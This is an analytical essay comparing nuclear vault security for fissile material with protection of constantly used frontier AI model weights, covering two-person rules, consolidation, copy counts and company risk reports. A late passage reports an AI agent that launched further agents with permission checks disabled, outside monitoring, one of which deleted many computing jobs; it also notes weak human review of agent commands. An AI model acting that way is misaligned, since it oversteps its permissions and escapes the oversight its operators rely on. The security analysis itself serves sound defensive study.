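# Constant use of frontier model weights compared with vaulted storage of fissile material

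## How nuclear security keeps access to fissile material small

Fissile material means plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain this reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of another isotope, uranium-235, and uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20%. A weapon needs very little plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium, a ball about nine centimetres across.

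Producing the material is the hard part. It takes enrichment plants, or else reactors and the chemical works that extract plutonium from their spent fuel, and few states have them. A thief skips all of that, so the rules on physical protection concentrate on the material itself. US regulators apply their strictest rules according to a weighted sum:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of plutonium + grams of uranium-233)

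Uranium-233, a rarer isotope, also works in weapons. The strictest rules begin at 5,000 formula grams. Five kilograms of uranium-235 meet that threshold, as do two kilograms of plutonium, or one kilogram of plutonium together with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. All of these amounts are less than a simple bomb needs, which leaves a margin in case someone steals material twice.

The other asset in the comparison is a file of weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. A model consists mostly of its weights, and whoever holds them can run it without its developer. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, occupies tens of thousands of accelerators (chips such as GPUs or TPUs) for weeks or months. Inference, running the trained model to produce output, needs far fewer chips for any one answer, so a thief of weights also skips the expensive stage. But plutonium keeps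 its military value for decades in storage, while weights earn money only when accelerators are computing with them.

The nuclear rules come from several bodies. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), better known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, advises governments on how to set up and maintain a protection regime. US export law gives this advice some force by requiring countries that receive US nuclear material to provide at least comparable protection, under a rule that FindLaw reproduces. Inside the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates private licensees. Part 73 of its rules covers physical protection, and Part 74 covers accounting. The Department of Energy governs its own weapons laboratories and plants by internal orders. All these regimes use access minimization, protecting the asset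 by keeping the people, places and occasions of access as few as possible.

### The vault

*Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* (section 73.46 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations) covers the layout of a licensed site. A licensee may store or process the material only in a "material access area", which must lie inside a larger protected area, so that anyone who reaches the material has passed at least three physical barriers. The IAEA recommendations use the same nesting and call the innermost zone the inner area.

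Material that could go directly into an explosive device, other than alloys and finished fuel, must be kept in a vault whenever it is not being processed. No single forceful action may be enough to get in and take the material, and breaking in must take longer than armed responders need to arrive. The site must also have a tactical response team of at least five on hand. The vault delays intruders only while its door is closed, so opening it forty times a day would remove much of its protection.

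Vault storage is designed for material that sits idle most of the time. The NRC has a separate provision for material in process, which the licensee must keep in locked compartments or locked equipment. The exception is when someone is personally attending the material, so a person can take the place of a lock while it is in use.

### Who may go in, and with whom

Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or open a protected asset alone. The NRC requires that access to a material access area include at least two individuals. The IAEA's definition is stricter because both people must be authorized and knowledgeable enough to tell whether what is happening is permitted. A second person who cannot tell a normal transfer from a theft adds little protection. The rule depends on access having a beginning and an end, being rare enough to justify the expense of a second person, and being slow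 enough for that person to follow.

The list of people eligible to enter is deliberately short. Under section 73.46, a licensee may give unescorted access only to people who are authorized for the material and need access for their work, and must limit activities in the area to those that require the material, its equipment or necessary maintenance. When an employee leaves, the site changes every key, lock and combination that person had access to. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) also limits enrolment in the Human Reliability Program, which screens people in the most sensitive nuclear jobs for medical, psychological and security problems. Contractors must enrol only the minimum number of people necessary for effective operations and review the list periodically.

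The minimum number of people "necessary for effective operations" depends on how much work there is to do with the material. A site that processes plutonium every day will have a longer access list than one that only stores it, because more of its jobs require contact with the material.

### Fewer sites

Consolidation means moving a dangerous asset into fewer buildings and sites so that there are fewer places to guard. Each site that holds weapon-usable material needs its own fences, alarms and armed guards, whether it holds ten kilograms or ten tonnes. The United States has cleared several such sites. In 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons complex, finished removing the most sensitive material from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, a single fortified storehouse opened in 2010 to store highly enriched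 uranium from older buildings.

A site cannot easily avoid the strictest rules by splitting its material into small lots. The Department of Energy uses the term "roll-up" for gathering several small lots into a quantity of a higher category. If a thief could credibly do this, the department's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) required the site to protect all the lots at the higher level. The 2026 order keeps the idea and lets federal officials at the site decide which arrangements need a roll-up analysis.

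Consolidation works if the people who need the material can come to it, or if they need it so seldom that an occasional guarded shipment is enough. It also relies on the fact that moving plutonium removes it from the old site, whereas copying model weights to a new site leaves the old copy in place.

### Material accountancy

Guards and locks can fail without anyone noticing. Material accountancy is the check on them: measuring and recording nuclear material so that a loss shows up as a gap in the books. The central quantity is the inventory difference:

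inventory difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Under the eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, the subpart of Part 74 that covers the largest holdings, a licensee must take a physical inventory at least every six months. It must investigate and report any difference between the inventory and its records that exceeds both three times the difference's standard error and a fixed amount (200 grams for plutonium, 300 grams for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). Every measurement has some error, so licensees can't expect a difference of exactly zero when they measure powders and solutions.

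Sealed items are much easier to track. Someone measures the contents once, the licensee has the measurement independently confirmed, and the container is then given a tamper-indicating seal or stored in a vault. After that, staff mostly need to confirm that the item is still there and the seal is intact, which they can do by sampling.

The NRC allows more time to detect missing items in a vault than elsewhere. Its strictest time limits apply to Category IA, roughly the material that is directly usable in a weapon and that one person could carry off unnoticed. For Category IA items in a vault, the sampling plan must have at least a 99% chance of detecting a loss of five formula kilograms within 30 days. For the same items elsewhere in the material access area, the limit is three working days. The longer limit makes sense if a closed vault is itself fair evidence that nothing has moved, but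 it would make little sense for a vault in constant use.

For material inside a process, licensees must use a statistical test with at least a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of five formula kilograms of Category IA material within three working days. The response begins at an alarm threshold, which the eCFR defines as a quantity the licensee calculates beforehand from the required probability of detection and the uncertainty of the test. If the estimated loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the licensee must generally suspend the related processing until it has carried out its planned investigation, though continuous processes may run for another 24 hours. The NRC thus assumes that a plant can stop. The six-monthly inventory also relies on this assumption, though to a lesser degree, because staff must impose a cutoff on transfers and processing to count everything exactly once.

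### One opening of a vault

Suppose two technicians need one can of plutonium oxide. The details vary from plant to plant, but the federal rules fix the outline.

At the edge of the protected area, guards check the technicians' authorization and use detection equipment to search them for firearms and explosives. The guard who makes the final decision to admit them sits behind bullet-resistant walls and windows. At the entrance to the material access area, two more armed guards verify identity and authorization again and search any packages for weapons. Neither technician may enter alone, so they go in together.

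The vault has a three-position combination lock that resists manipulation, according to the definition reproduced on FindLaw. Its alarm responds to entry, exit and movement, and cameras send pictures to two separate alarm stations. Because a corrupt alarm operator could help a thief, someone other than the operator must be present or know about each visit. Under a rule on FindLaw's site, each vault at a research reactor or other non-power reactor with enough of the material is a separate material access area, so permission to enter one vault does not cover another.

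Inside, the technicians match the can to its record and check the seal. Staff must record how much material leaves storage and enters the process. If the can moves to an area under someone else's responsibility, they must document the transfer with signatures. Once a technician breaks the seal, staff can no longer rely on the old measurement for the material that is left, and they have to measure it again for the next inventory.

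Technicians take longer to leave the area than to enter it. Each of them goes through two separate searches for concealed material, and a team of at least two people who don't have access to the area searches the tools, containers and trash. The licensee keeps the accounting records for at least three years, and the accounting system must be able to catch falsified entries by any one employee, whatever their position, and some kinds of collusion between two.

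Moving one can of oxide requires two technicians, two armed guards, the staff of two alarm stations and two searchers, though the guards may also do the searching. A plant can accept this because the move is not urgent.

### From the vault to the data centre

American regulators are moving away from this degree of prescription. The Department of Energy's order, approved in August 2026, cancels the 2021 one and leaves vault construction, locks and keys, and the frequency of inventories to site plans that federal officials approve. The old requirements stay in force in existing contracts until somebody formally changes them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from June, would likewise shift physical security from prescriptive rules towards performance-based criteria. This matters for anyone who wants to borrow from nuclear security,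 because a vault requirement is hard to apply to a running computer, while a requirement to defeat a specified attacker can apply to anything. The second kind of requirement gives much less guidance on how to meet it.

RAND, an American research organization, set out the best-known scale for protecting model weights in a 2024 report. The scale takes the second approach and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand the standard operations of leading states' cyber services, and SL5 should plausibly withstand those states' top-priority operations. The SL5 Standard is a separate attempt to turn that last level into engineering requirements.

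Some specific measures in the AI documents, though, come quite directly from nuclear security. RAND recommended that developers centralize all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems and cut the number of people with access, which are the same measures as consolidation and the short access list. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, includes "dual authorization", which it also calls two-person control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called in 2023 for two-party control over the systems used to build frontier models, and in May 2025 it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among the protections it had put in place.

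In the 2023 adaptation of the two-person rule to model weights, an engineer asks a colleague for time-limited access and gives a business reason. The colleague approves the session but need not watch it, whereas the second technician in a vault is present the whole time. The rule also covers only people, so a server can load the weights to answer a customer's question without a colleague's approval.

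A deployed model's weights stay in accelerator memory day and night, in many copies, and the chips must read them to produce every answer. The nuclear measures come from a setting where each access is a separate event that someone can schedule, watch and record. How well would they work for an asset in constant use?

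## Where frontier weights are held and who can reach them

A can of plutonium oxide in a vault sits in one room, and only a short list of people can reach it. A frontier model's weights can be reached through a much larger set of copies, machines, sites, people and software, and that set grows over the model's life.

RAND (2024) listed five environments in which a developer must protect weights: training, research, internal deployment for the developer's own staff, public deployment through an API (which lets customers' software send requests to the model), and deployment on the premises of another organization, which runs the model. Researchers keep testing and modifying a model after it goes on sale, so the same weights can be in several of these environments at once.

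### The life of a weight file

The weights change constantly during training. Hardware failures are common with so many accelerators working at once, so the training software regularly saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which the run can restart. Early checkpoints are worth little to a thief, but the last few are nearly as good as the finished model.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights in accelerator memory, argues that developers can control weights closely during training because the weights are short-lived and stay on a small number of tightly managed clusters. The people with access to the weights are the engineers who run the training job and the administrators who maintain the cluster. Some of those administrators may work for another company. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes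 research clusters built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

A finished checkpoint goes into storage, where it most resembles plutonium in a vault. In June 2024 OpenAI required several people to approve any grant of access to the research storage that held its weights, and grants expired unless someone renewed them. Private network links reduced the storage's exposure to the internet, and the research environment could send traffic only to approved destinations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European rules, adds that the company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit and keeps detailed logs of access.

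Staff then load the weights onto research machines for several kinds of work, which call for different degrees of access:

- **Evaluation.** Someone testing whether the model could help with a cyberattack mostly needs to send it prompts and read its answers.
- **Fine-tuning.** Engineers train the model further on new data. This produces either a small file of changes or a complete new set of weights, as large as the original and at least as useful to a thief.
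- **Interpretability.** Researchers who study how the model computes its answers need to record the numbers that pass between its layers, and sometimes they examine the weights themselves.

Research makes it hard to keep the access list short, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will be worth running. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its researchers needed enough access to be productive, and that exceptions to its controls were sometimes vital, with other safeguards to compensate.

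Internal deployment gives employees across the company access to the model, often before the public has it. They use it to write code or analyse data, usually through a chat window or a programming tool. If the model works as an agent, it also runs programs on the company's machines, so it becomes part of the software that the developer has to contain. OpenAI reports that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments) and restricts their outgoing connections by default.

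Serving a model to the public creates more copies of its weights. When a service starts, the serving software loads the weights into a server's ordinary memory and then passes them over an internal link to the accelerators' memory, where they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues note that one deployment may answer millions of requests without reloading the weights. Customers expect the service to be available at all hours, which, as RAND observed, limits how far a developer can isolate the model.

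Control over a rented server is also divided between the developer, which runs the software, and the cloud company, which owns the server, its internal links and the network around it. According to Jain and colleagues, other cloud customers may share the same racks and sometimes the same physical machine, and the developer cannot audit them or the people who operate the infrastructure. A plutonium plant has a single licensee, which answers to the regulator for the building, the equipment and everyone inside.

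### How many copies

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. It is only an illustration, and it does not describe any particular company's model or fleet. The number of running copies is:

copies = accelerators serving the model ÷ accelerators needed for one copy

RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, based on an outside estimate for GPT-4. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and each accelerator chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, a copy needs at least 11 chips (2,000 / 192 = 10.4). The chips also need working memory for the requests they are processing, so suppose the developer uses 16, which is often two servers of eight. Together they have 3,072 gigabytes, which leaves a little over a terabyte for working memory. A fleet of 100,000 chips would then hold 6,250 complete copies.

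The result depends heavily on the size of the model:

| Size of weights | Fewest chips that can hold them | Chips assumed per copy | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 6 | 8 | 12,500 |
| 2 terabytes | 11 | 16 | 6,250 |
| 4 terabytes | 21 | 32 | 3,125 |

These figures are upper bounds for a fleet of this size, because no developer uses every chip for one model. If a quarter of the fleet served the 2-terabyte model, there would be about 1,560 copies. A developer might also spread each copy over more chips to get faster answers, further reducing the number. But the table leaves out files in storage, checkpoints and fine-tuned versions.

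Each chip in this example holds about 125 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the model, so reading one chip would not give a thief the whole model. But the sixteen chips are in two adjacent servers, and anyone who controls both servers can reach all of it.

The number of separate operators and sites holding the weights probably matters more for security than the number of chips. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND warned that comprehensive protection elsewhere does not help if a less secure copy exists. Each company that holds a copy in its own building adds another set of administrators, another network and another physical security team. But six thousand copies in one building, running the same software behind the same guards, may be little harder to protect than six hundred.

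### Clouds, chips and countries

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on three families of accelerator: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The company says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes the service more resilient. Each family needs its own low-level software to run the model, so using three also increases the amount of code that handles the weights.

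Customers can buy Claude on the three largest clouds, through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. Anthropic has also announced a second route through Amazon that offers its full developer platform inside an Amazon account. Tom's Hardware reported that the deal that brought Claude to Microsoft's cloud covered a further gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. According to Converge Digest, a trade publication, Anthropic also gets computing power from smaller cloud firms, capacity leased from a competitor and its own custom-built facilities.

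Microsoft sells both OpenAI's GPT models and Claude, which come from competing developers. But a cloud company that sells a model does not necessarily hold its weights, because it can pass customers' requests to machines that another company runs. Counting the clouds that sell a model may therefore overstate the number of operators that hold it.

Deployment abroad adds foreign sites and partners. In its security policy for OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with other governments, OpenAI promises that no person or organization will gain access to its models without its direct approval. It also promises to evaluate the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. These promises are meant to minimize access, but it is less clear how a developer would enforce the approval requirement against a host that controls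 the building and the land.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the New Mexico national laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model, according to Vox's April 2026 report *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

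Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed the deployment that August, though its announcement does not describe how the weights arrived. By then Venado was on a classified network and running o3 for national security research. The machine has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining a processor with an Nvidia accelerator. At the 16 chips per copy assumed above, it could hold at most 160 copies of o3. The true figure depends on o3's size, which OpenAI has not published, and on how much of the machine the laboratory sets aside for the model.

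The journey resembled a shipment of nuclear material, with a locked container, an armed escort and a known destination. But OpenAI still had o3 after the briefcases left, and the laboratory started using its copy immediately. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on the model surprisingly fast.

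The same computing centre also stores some data much more like a vault does. Vox describes a library of magnetic tapes there, holding nuclear data too sensitive to keep on any accessible network. A robot fetches a tape when someone needs it. The laboratory could hardly store o3's weights that way and still let scientists use the model from their desks.

Los Alamos restricted network access to the frontier model it runs on its Venado supercomputer. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, and scientists at Los Alamos share it with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of ongoing research projects, Vox reported. The Los Alamos case shows that a frontier model can run in a closed setting with many users. It is weaker evidence about commercial services, whose customers are on the open internet.

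### Four kinds of access

"Access to the model" can mean four different things, and estimates of how many people have it vary greatly depending on the meaning.

By far the largest group can **query** the model, sending it text and receiving answers. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT on a US military platform with 3 million civilian and military users. No nuclear site would admit nearly that many people to a vault, but querying a model doesn't give these users access to its weight files. They are more like the customers of a nuclear power station, who use its electricity without going near the fuel. The comparison isn't exact, because a model's answers carry some information about its weights.

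A far smaller group can **read the weight files**. This is the nearest equivalent to unescorted entry to a material access area, and OpenAI's approvals and expiring grants control it more directly than other kinds of access. Few jobs should require it. RAND noted that developers use weights frequently but that most uses do not require freely reading the whole set. An evaluator, for example, can do most of the work through the same kind of interface a customer uses.

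Other people can change the software that runs the model. That software has to read the weights to load them, so a malicious engineer without permission to open the weight files could still make it write a copy somewhere else. OpenAI's 2024 rules for its research infrastructure required several people to approve any code before it was deployed, and limited who could start the automated systems that build and install it. OpenAI also checked the configuration automatically at every change, usually several times a day. At that pace, reviewers have much less time for each change than a second technician has to watch a can of oxide leave a vault.

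Outside programmers also partly belong to this group. PyTorch and vLLM, the frameworks that Jain and colleagues used in their experiments, are open-source projects with contributors from many organizations. An AI developer that runs such code next to its weights is trusting people it does not employ. RAND therefore recommended that, in systems meant to stop insiders and criminal syndicates, any code with access to the weights use as little external code as possible.

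Finally, **machine administrators** install drivers, replace failed parts, manage the network and decide who can log in. On a rented server, the developer's staff do some of this work and the cloud company's staff do the rest. At Los Alamos, the laboratory does at least part of it. Unless the hardware prevents it, an administrator with enough control over a server may be able to read its memory or grant new permissions, even if they are not on the official list of readers.

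There are much better published figures on users than on the other three groups. OpenAI put the number of scientists at the US national laboratories at about 15,000, which is the upper limit on potential users there but doesn't show who maintains the machines. Neither OpenAI's 2024 account of its research infrastructure nor its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the number of people who can read its weights, although both describe how the company approves those people.

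The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers cut that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Even a count in the low tens would understate access if it included only people with permission to open the files and left out software engineers and administrators who could obtain the same weights by another route.

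## The view that constant use defeats access minimization

One view is that access minimization cannot protect weights as well as it protects fissile material, however carefully a developer applies it. A developer that kept almost everyone and everything away from its weights would have nothing to sell.

The premise comes from OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which says that weights have to be available online because nearly all the benefit society gets from them comes from using them online. Customers must be able to send requests to the machines that hold the weights, and researchers need the weights on their own infrastructure to develop new models. Someone has to decrypt and deploy the files before they can be used, and an attacker who compromises the machines involved may get the weights. RAND's 2024 report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, starts from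 the same need for high availability.

OpenAI contrasted weights with other valuable secrets that can stay offline. Secure web browsing depends on root keys held by organizations called certificate authorities. An authority can keep a root key permanently offline, split it so that several people must combine their parts to use it, and physically guard the hardware. This works because the authority seldom needs the root key. It uses lesser keys for daily work and can replace them if they are stolen. A model has no equivalent of these lesser keys, because the copy that answers customers is the complete model.

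Special chips can hold a secret key and use it online without ever releasing it, but OpenAI noted that these chips can perform only a limited range of operations. Running a frontier model takes terabytes of weights and several servers, far more than the one short calculation needed to sign a message. People who think weights can be protected while in use hope that copy-resistant interfaces will achieve a similar result for whole models.

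OpenAI itself proposed six security measures, and its data centre plans included two-person rules and extensive fortification. It did not conclude that access controls are futile, a stronger claim that depends on how well each nuclear measure would work in a data centre that runs continuously.

### Nuclear measures in a running data centre

Encryption is the closest equivalent to a vault for a weight file, since a thief can't use an encrypted file without the key. But ordinary storage encryption protects only the stored copies. In the earlier illustration, a fleet of 100,000 chips held 6,250 running copies of a 2-terabyte model. On ordinary accelerators, all of those copies would stay decrypted in memory while the service ran. Nuclear rules allow a person to guard material in use instead of locking it up, but no one stands guard at each server.

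Cutting the machines off from other networks would help, and OpenAI wanted its most sensitive work to run without an internet connection where possible. It also acknowledged that computing infrastructure must be managed, which requires access to it.

Under the **two-person rule**, a second person would have to approve each load of the weights. If each of the 6,250 copies reloads its weights sixteen times a year because of updates, crashes and maintenance, the fleet makes 100,000 loads a year, or about 274 a day. Spending two minutes on each approval would take about 3,300 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs. A large AI company could easily afford that. But the nuclear rule relies on a second person who can tell a normal transfer from a theft, and an approver would learn very little from a request that looked just like the previous ten thousand.

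Anthropic has seen this happen with its programming agent, Claude Code, which usually asks employees before it runs a command they have not already allowed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. The likely reason was that almost none of the commands are malicious, so employees become less careful. Most users also approved code changes automatically. Someone approving thousands of routine loads of model weights would probably become careless in the same way.

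There are too many loads for two people to approve each one, so it is better to apply the two-person rule to the software that loads the weights. Two engineers can review each change to that software, and their review then covers every load until the next change. This works only if nobody can alter the software or read the server's memory without going through the same review, and administrators often can.

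Constant service also lengthens the access list. There are 168 hours in a week, so covering one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and covering it with a pair takes more than eight. A large fleet needs staff to cover its storage, network, accelerators and serving software, and some of those staff work for the cloud company. A developer could apply the Department of Energy's test, the minimum number of people necessary for effective operations, in good faith and still have a long list.

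**Consolidation** faces a similar difficulty, because a developer that needs more computing power usually has to put weights in more places. Restricting who may use a model does not necessarily help. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, Anthropic offered its Mythos 5 model by invitation only because of its skill at hacking. But its general-release model, Fable 5, had identical weights. Fable 5 differed in having broader classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. Limiting who could use Mythos 5 therefore did not reduce the number of machines from which a thief could take its weights.

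An inventory cannot detect that weights have been copied. If someone copies one of the 6,250 running models, the next count will still be 6,250, and the inventory difference will be zero. Because nothing is missing, the NRC's three-day and thirty-day limits for detecting a loss have no equivalent for weights.

Constant use is not the main reason for that last failure, because a thief who copied an idle file would also leave nothing missing from the inventory. But constant use does make the theft harder to notice. Any attempt to read a file sealed in storage is suspicious, so a simple alarm is enough. In a fleet that makes 274 legitimate loads a day, an unauthorized load may well look normal.

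### The arithmetic of repeated access

Even a measure that works almost every time can fail if people and machines rely on it often enough. If there are n accesses to an asset, and each carries the same independent risk p of a loss, then:

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p) is the chance that a single access ends safely, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n accesses do. If p were 1 in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one loss would be 0.05% for a vault that staff open 50 times in a year and 63% for a fleet that loads its weights 100,000 times.

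| Accesses in a year | Risk of 1 in 100,000 each | Risk of 1 in 10 million each | Risk of 1 in 1 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 0.000005% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

This is the most striking argument for the view, but it relies on the assumption that loading weights is as risky as opening a vault. To match the vault's 0.05% risk, each load would have to be about 2,000 times safer, with a risk of 1 in 200 million. That standard may not be very demanding, because an automated load follows the same steps every time and no person needs to see the file, whereas a technician in a vault has plutonium within reach and might have been bribed. If the risk were 1 in a billion per load, the fleet would be safer than the vault.

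The assumption of independence is even harder to defend. Nearly all the loads run the same software, so they tend to be safe or exposed together. In the extreme case, the entire risk comes from one shared flaw, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the flaw exists and someone exploits it that year. Each load then carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, and so does the whole year, whether the fleet makes 50 loads or 100,000. Depending on how the risks are related, the same p and n can give an annual risk anywhere from 0.001% to 100%, and the 63% figure holds only if the loads are independent.

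Counting loads also misses much of the exposure. A server might load the weights once and hold them in memory for a month, and an administrator could try to read them at any point during that time. Counting the people with standing access makes more sense. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 0.3% with 30 such people and 4.9% with 500.

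These figures support short access lists, and the independence they assume is more reasonable for people than for copies of one program. But if a two-person rule meant that a theft required two willing insiders, the chance that the 500 included at least two would be about 0.12%, and those two would still have to find each other. A long list with a two-person rule that nobody can bypass could therefore be safer than a short list without one.

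The formula also leaves out the thief's freedom to go after the least secure copy.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards for models that could give real help to someone planning serious harm. In 2025 the company removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats covered by the standard's security requirements. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined them as insiders who "have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that handle the weights. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so an engineer of ordinary ability could qualify.

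Anthropic's security target leaves out many of the people whose work keeps its models running. This is probably the best evidence from practice for the view that constant use defeats access minimization. Anthropic's two-party control applies to people who would count as sophisticated insiders simply because they can request access. The control may well stop some of them, but Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 protections as a whole would.

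Critics complained that the exclusion could cover hundreds of people and that readers of the policy would not easily realize this. They also asked whether it extended to executives at the cloud companies that host Claude, who might be able to order their staff to retrieve the weights. Others replied that the policy treats those companies as outside suppliers, for which Anthropic must document separate safeguards. That classification doesn't establish how well the safeguards would work against a cloud company's own administrators.

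Anthropic repeated the exclusion in its August 2026 risk report, along with one for state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. According to ai.rud.is, the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers and insiders. It expected the problem to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. That reason is close to a direct statement of the view, but the others have less to do with constant use. Anthropic expected models, and with them attackers, to improve faster than defences. It also thought theft would become more tempting as it closed off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on the original's answers.

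One incident in the August report suggests otherwise. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. They never obtained its weights. So a developer can lose control over who queries a model and still keep its weights secure, although there is no sign that these contractors were trying to steal them.

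### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, said on the record that neither fully met SL3.

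Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a serious limitation. An outsider can read a company's policies and interview former employees, but can't easily check who is able to read a weight file or whether the network is properly divided. The assessors could have missed good protections or weaknesses.

The objection matters most for the exact rating. Anthropic had already conceded in August that it could not reliably stop the most capable state attackers, so RAND's assessment is not needed to show that it falls short of the top of the scale. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders also makes a rating just below SL3 plausible, because SL3 covers insiders. There is less evidence about OpenAI, so its rating depends more on the unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT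 Reports* (2026) adds that the levels describe the companies, not their individual models. Either company might protect an unreleased model better than one it serves around the world.

### Constant use or too little investment?

The ratings alone cannot show why the two companies fall short, because both serve their models on a huge scale and received about the same rating. It would be more informative to compare two developers with similar fleets and very different security budgets, or one developer's security before and after it withdrew a model from service.

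Some known weaknesses have little to do with serving customers. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker observed that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to move the weights back into data centres. No customer needs a copy on a laptop, so a developer could remove those copies without affecting its service.

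An incident in Anthropic's August report looks similar. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor these extra agents. Anthropic found out when one of the agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, and the cluster still runs.

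Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, blamed the companies' priorities. She said that the labs "could do a lot more" and that governments should require it (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic partly agrees. It said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it would have to improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically", and it listed security against theft and sabotage among the main areas. The February risk report also attributed the gap in protection against insiders and states to a need for more security investment, though it did not say whether money alone would be enough.

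According to Mehta, Rosen's proposed remedies include stricter control of suppliers, which a developer can largely achieve by spending money. But Rosen also wanted the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict employees' access, and expected these measures to slow the development of models. If so, they would slow it because people use the weights so much, and a larger security budget would not remove the delay.

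The shortfall at SL3 looks mostly like underinvestment, since banks also defend against criminals and insiders while running computer systems day and night. Underinvestment seems a weaker explanation for the gap between SL3 and SL5, where the attacker is a leading state. Such a state can study one company for years, recruit an administrator or attack through a supplier, and a large access footprint gives it more opportunities to do each. Even against a state, the people who can reach the weights matter more than how often a server loads them.

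## The view that protection can be built around use

Supporters of a second view accept that a deployed model has to run day and night. But a thief needs a copy of the weights, and a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy. On this view, access minimization still works if developers apply it to reading and copying the weights and leave people free to use the model.

### Using weights without reading them

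RAND's 2024 report distinguished using weights from reading them, because most uses do not need flexible read access, meaning the freedom to read any part of the full set. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the report's lead author said that in some sense everybody already has access to frontier weights, but only through a very limited interface, and that developers need something similar for their own staff.

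The distinction changes which events a security team should count. A person reading or copying the weight files is a closer match for a technician picking up a can of plutonium than a routine load of the weights is, because each load is a machine running a fixed program. The fleet in the earlier illustration loaded its weights 100,000 times a year, while the vault was opened 50 times, but a developer may be able to keep people's access to the files rare however many questions its customers ask.

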